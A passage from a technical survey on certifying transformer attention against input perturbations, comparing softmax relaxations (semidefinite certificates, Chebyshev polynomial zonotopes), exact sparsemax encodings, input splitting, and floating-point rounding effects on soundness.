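The result covers the first attention layer. Multiplying a set with h terms by a set with k terms produces hk terms, so after several layers there are too many to compute with. The method therefore keeps the largest terms and puts the rest into a box. For deeper layers, it replaces all the layers below with a linear function around the original input, plus an error term. It estimates this error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* calls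 all its results sound, but those that rely on this estimate are not proofs, because sampling can miss the largest error. A search over 450 combinations of input and perturbation size found no counterexample. The method also has a proven but much looser bound on the error.

Ataei links weights and values as well. His certificate introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities and arranges these variables in a matrix. A matrix of true products never has negative eigenvalues, so the certificate requires the same of this matrix. For softmax, it uses the logarithm t_j of each weight a_j. A convex solver can represent the constraint a_j ≥ exp(t_j) exactly, and a chord of the exponential bounds a_j from above.

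The chord lies above the exponential by at most

U_j w_j² / 8, with w_j = log(U_j / L_j).

In the three-token example with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the chord's error is 0.124 per token. Halving the range of the scores reduces it to 0.025, about a fifth, whereas the score-box bound for the three equal scores only became half as wide. Ataei proves that the error of the whole certificate also shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, and that no better rate holds for this relaxation.

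He tested the certificate on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on all of them, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover single heads, with the perturbation applied directly to each head's normalised input tokens. To certify the output of the whole model, the verifier would still have to carry the perturbation through the earlier layers and bound everything after the head.

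### Softmax as a polynomial in shared symbols

Softmax itself can also keep the shared symbols. Xie and Alanwar describe a way to do this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, released in November 2026. For a row of three tokens, let d_1 and d_2 be the scores of the other two tokens minus the score of token i. Then

L_i = d_1 + log(1 + exp(d_2 − d_1))

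a_i = 1 / (1 + exp(L_i)).

If all three scores are equal, L_i is log 2 and a_i is one third. The subtractions are exact in a polynomial zonotope. The two remaining steps each apply a function of one variable, which the method replaces with a polynomial plus a proven error bound. Composing exponentials with a reciprocal would be more direct, but when the score ranges are wide, the bounds on the denominator can again include zero.

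A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole interval. For the sigmoid between −4 and 4, the largest error at degree 10 is 3.46 with Taylor and 0.00044 with Chebyshev.

All the weights are polynomials in the same noise symbols, so much of their variation cancels when the verifier adds or subtracts them. But the method does not impose the sum-to-one condition, and each weight has its own error term. With two tokens and a score difference between −1 and 1, the linear zonotope allowed the sum to range from 0.93 to 1.07. A degree-4 Chebyshev polynomial for the sigmoid has an error of about 0.0001, so if the error bounds were that tight, the sum would stay within about 0.0002 of one.

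The published tests of the softmax method are small. One uses three scores with midpoints 1.5, 0 and −1, and measures how far each can move before the first token may no longer have the largest weight. The exact limit is 0.75. Plain interval arithmetic proves a limit of 0.456, and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 1, 4 and 8 prove limits of 0.614, 0.622 and 0.613. Higher degrees barely help because other parts of the set representation limit the result.

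The scores in this test are independent, so it reveals little of the method's main advantage. Simpler methods do better on it. Using the exact range of each weight separately proves a radius of about 0.69. Vertex-Softmax proves the full 0.75, as does comparing the scores without softmax.

In another test, where the scores shared noise symbols, a linear description of two of the weights covered 6.3 times the true area, while a degree-8 Chebyshev description covered 1.3 times. This suggests that polynomials give tighter bounds when scores are related, but the figures come from a prototype, and Xie and Alanwar have not tested the method inside a full transformer or compared it with DeepT.

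Xie and Alanwar also write that softmax "has no sound set-level treatment in the literature", but DeepT provided one in 2021, using zonotopes. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite DeepT as a sound linear relaxation and claim only that their own treatment is the first polynomial one.

The narrower claim is more plausible. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) handled ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Softmax over two tokens is a sigmoid of the score difference, so the method could already be applied to two-token rows, but not to longer ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), whose authors include Xie and Alanwar, propagates polynomial zonotopes through attention but uses separate error terms for the softmax step.

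### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

Another way to avoid softmax relaxations is to build the network without softmax. Sparsemax maps the scores to the nearest point of the simplex. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

a_j = max(s_j − τ, 0)

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give τ = −0.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give the third token 0.186.

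Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can represent it exactly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses binary variables to record the order of the scores and which weights are positive, and quadratic constraints to represent the products of queries, keys and values. The resulting problem keeps every dependence that a score box discards, and its solution is the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction.

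Exact encoding limits how large a network can be. The tested models have about 1,600 neurons and predict from ten time steps of driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. For a one-layer model in which only the last time step could change, the encoding had about 2,500 binary variables. Solving it took 2,367 seconds on average over five samples, or 223 seconds with tighter intervals and a search that started close to the original input. The model also used a simplified layer normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

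In this application sparsemax did not reduce accuracy. With one layer and the simplified normalisation, the sparsemax model classified 98.31% of the test cases correctly and the softmax model 97.95%. But a proof about a sparsemax network does not apply to a softmax network, even one with the same parameters, so anyone who wants to use this method has to train and deploy the sparsemax version. Exact verification also does not make a network robust. Liao and colleagues proved that 69 of 100 test points were safe for their transformers at a distance of 0.01, compared with all 100 for similar-sized networks without attention.

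### Splitting the input region

Branch and bound splits the inputs and leaves the network unchanged. In the example with three equal scores, the true value is 1. Cutting the range of t into ten equal parts raises the lower bound from 0.636 to 0.966, because the scores can differ by at most 0.1 within each part.

This takes ten calculations with one variable and 10^d with d variables that all need the same division, so practical verifiers split only where the estimated gain is largest. This growth is consistent with the many undecided problems in the comparison with Vertex-CROWN.

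### Rounding

Softmax weights sum to one in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the weights it computes may not sum to exactly one.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes how rounding can make a weight exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, where a number much below 10⁻⁷ is lost when added to 1. Standard software first subtracts the largest score from every score. If two scores differ by 20, the terms in the denominator are 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and their computed sum is exactly 1. The first weight is therefore exactly 1, while the second remains positive.

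The excess is negligible with two tokens but can be larger with many. If one token has a score of 20 and 100,000 tokens have a score of 0, a program that adds the terms one at a time, starting with the largest, loses every small term. The denominator stays at 1, and the stored weights add up to about 1.0002. Adding the small terms first avoids most of the error. *No Soundness in the Real World* stresses this dependence on order.

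An offset shared by all the coefficients makes the error larger. If every coefficient is 100, these weights give about 100.02 instead of 100, assuming the rest of the calculation is exact. A verifier that replaces one weight with one minus the others would return exactly 100 and leave out this error.

The remedy is to allow for an error δ in the total. If the computed weights sum to between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, then for any number t

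c·a ≥ t + Σ_j (c_j − t) a_j − |t|δ.

This is the earlier Lagrange multiplier bound, lowered by |t|δ. The verifier must also widen the range of each weight to account for rounding. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) proves that, without overflow or underflow, the relative error of each softmax output is at most of order nu, where n is the number of tokens and u is the relative error of one operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for 1,000 tokens δ is roughly 0.00006. With t = 101, |t|δ is about 0.006.

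The argument that a weight is largest at a corner of the score box assumes that the weight always rises with its own score, and rounding can also break this assumption. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that softsign, another activation function, never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier of deployed code would need either a proof that the code's softmax has no such decreases or an error margin that covers them.

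The verifier's own calculations round as well. Rezazadeh and Davoodi give a version of Vertex-Softmax that guards against this with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, exp(0.5) lies between 1.648 and 1.649, and exp(−0.5) between 0.606 and 0.607. For c = (0, 1, 2), the smallest candidate then lies between

(3 × 0.606) / (1.649 + 2 × 0.607) and (3 × 0.607) / (1.648 + 2 × 0.606)

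or, after rounding outward again, between 0.634 and 0.637. The verifier uses 0.634, which is safely below the exact minimum of 0.636. The algorithm does this for all n + 1 candidates and returns the smallest lower end.

They checked this version on 360 random score boxes with up to eight tokens, and on one box with a very large range of values, and found no violations. This version protects the calculation for one row only. Ordinary floating-point software still computes the score intervals, the bounds on later layers, and the reported certification rates. In the Fashion-MNIST test at ε = 0.02, no certified margin was between 0 and 0.0001, so a rounding error would have to be larger than 0.0001 to make an unproved case look proved. Such mistakes are therefore unlikely but still possible, and this result does not address rounding in the network itself.
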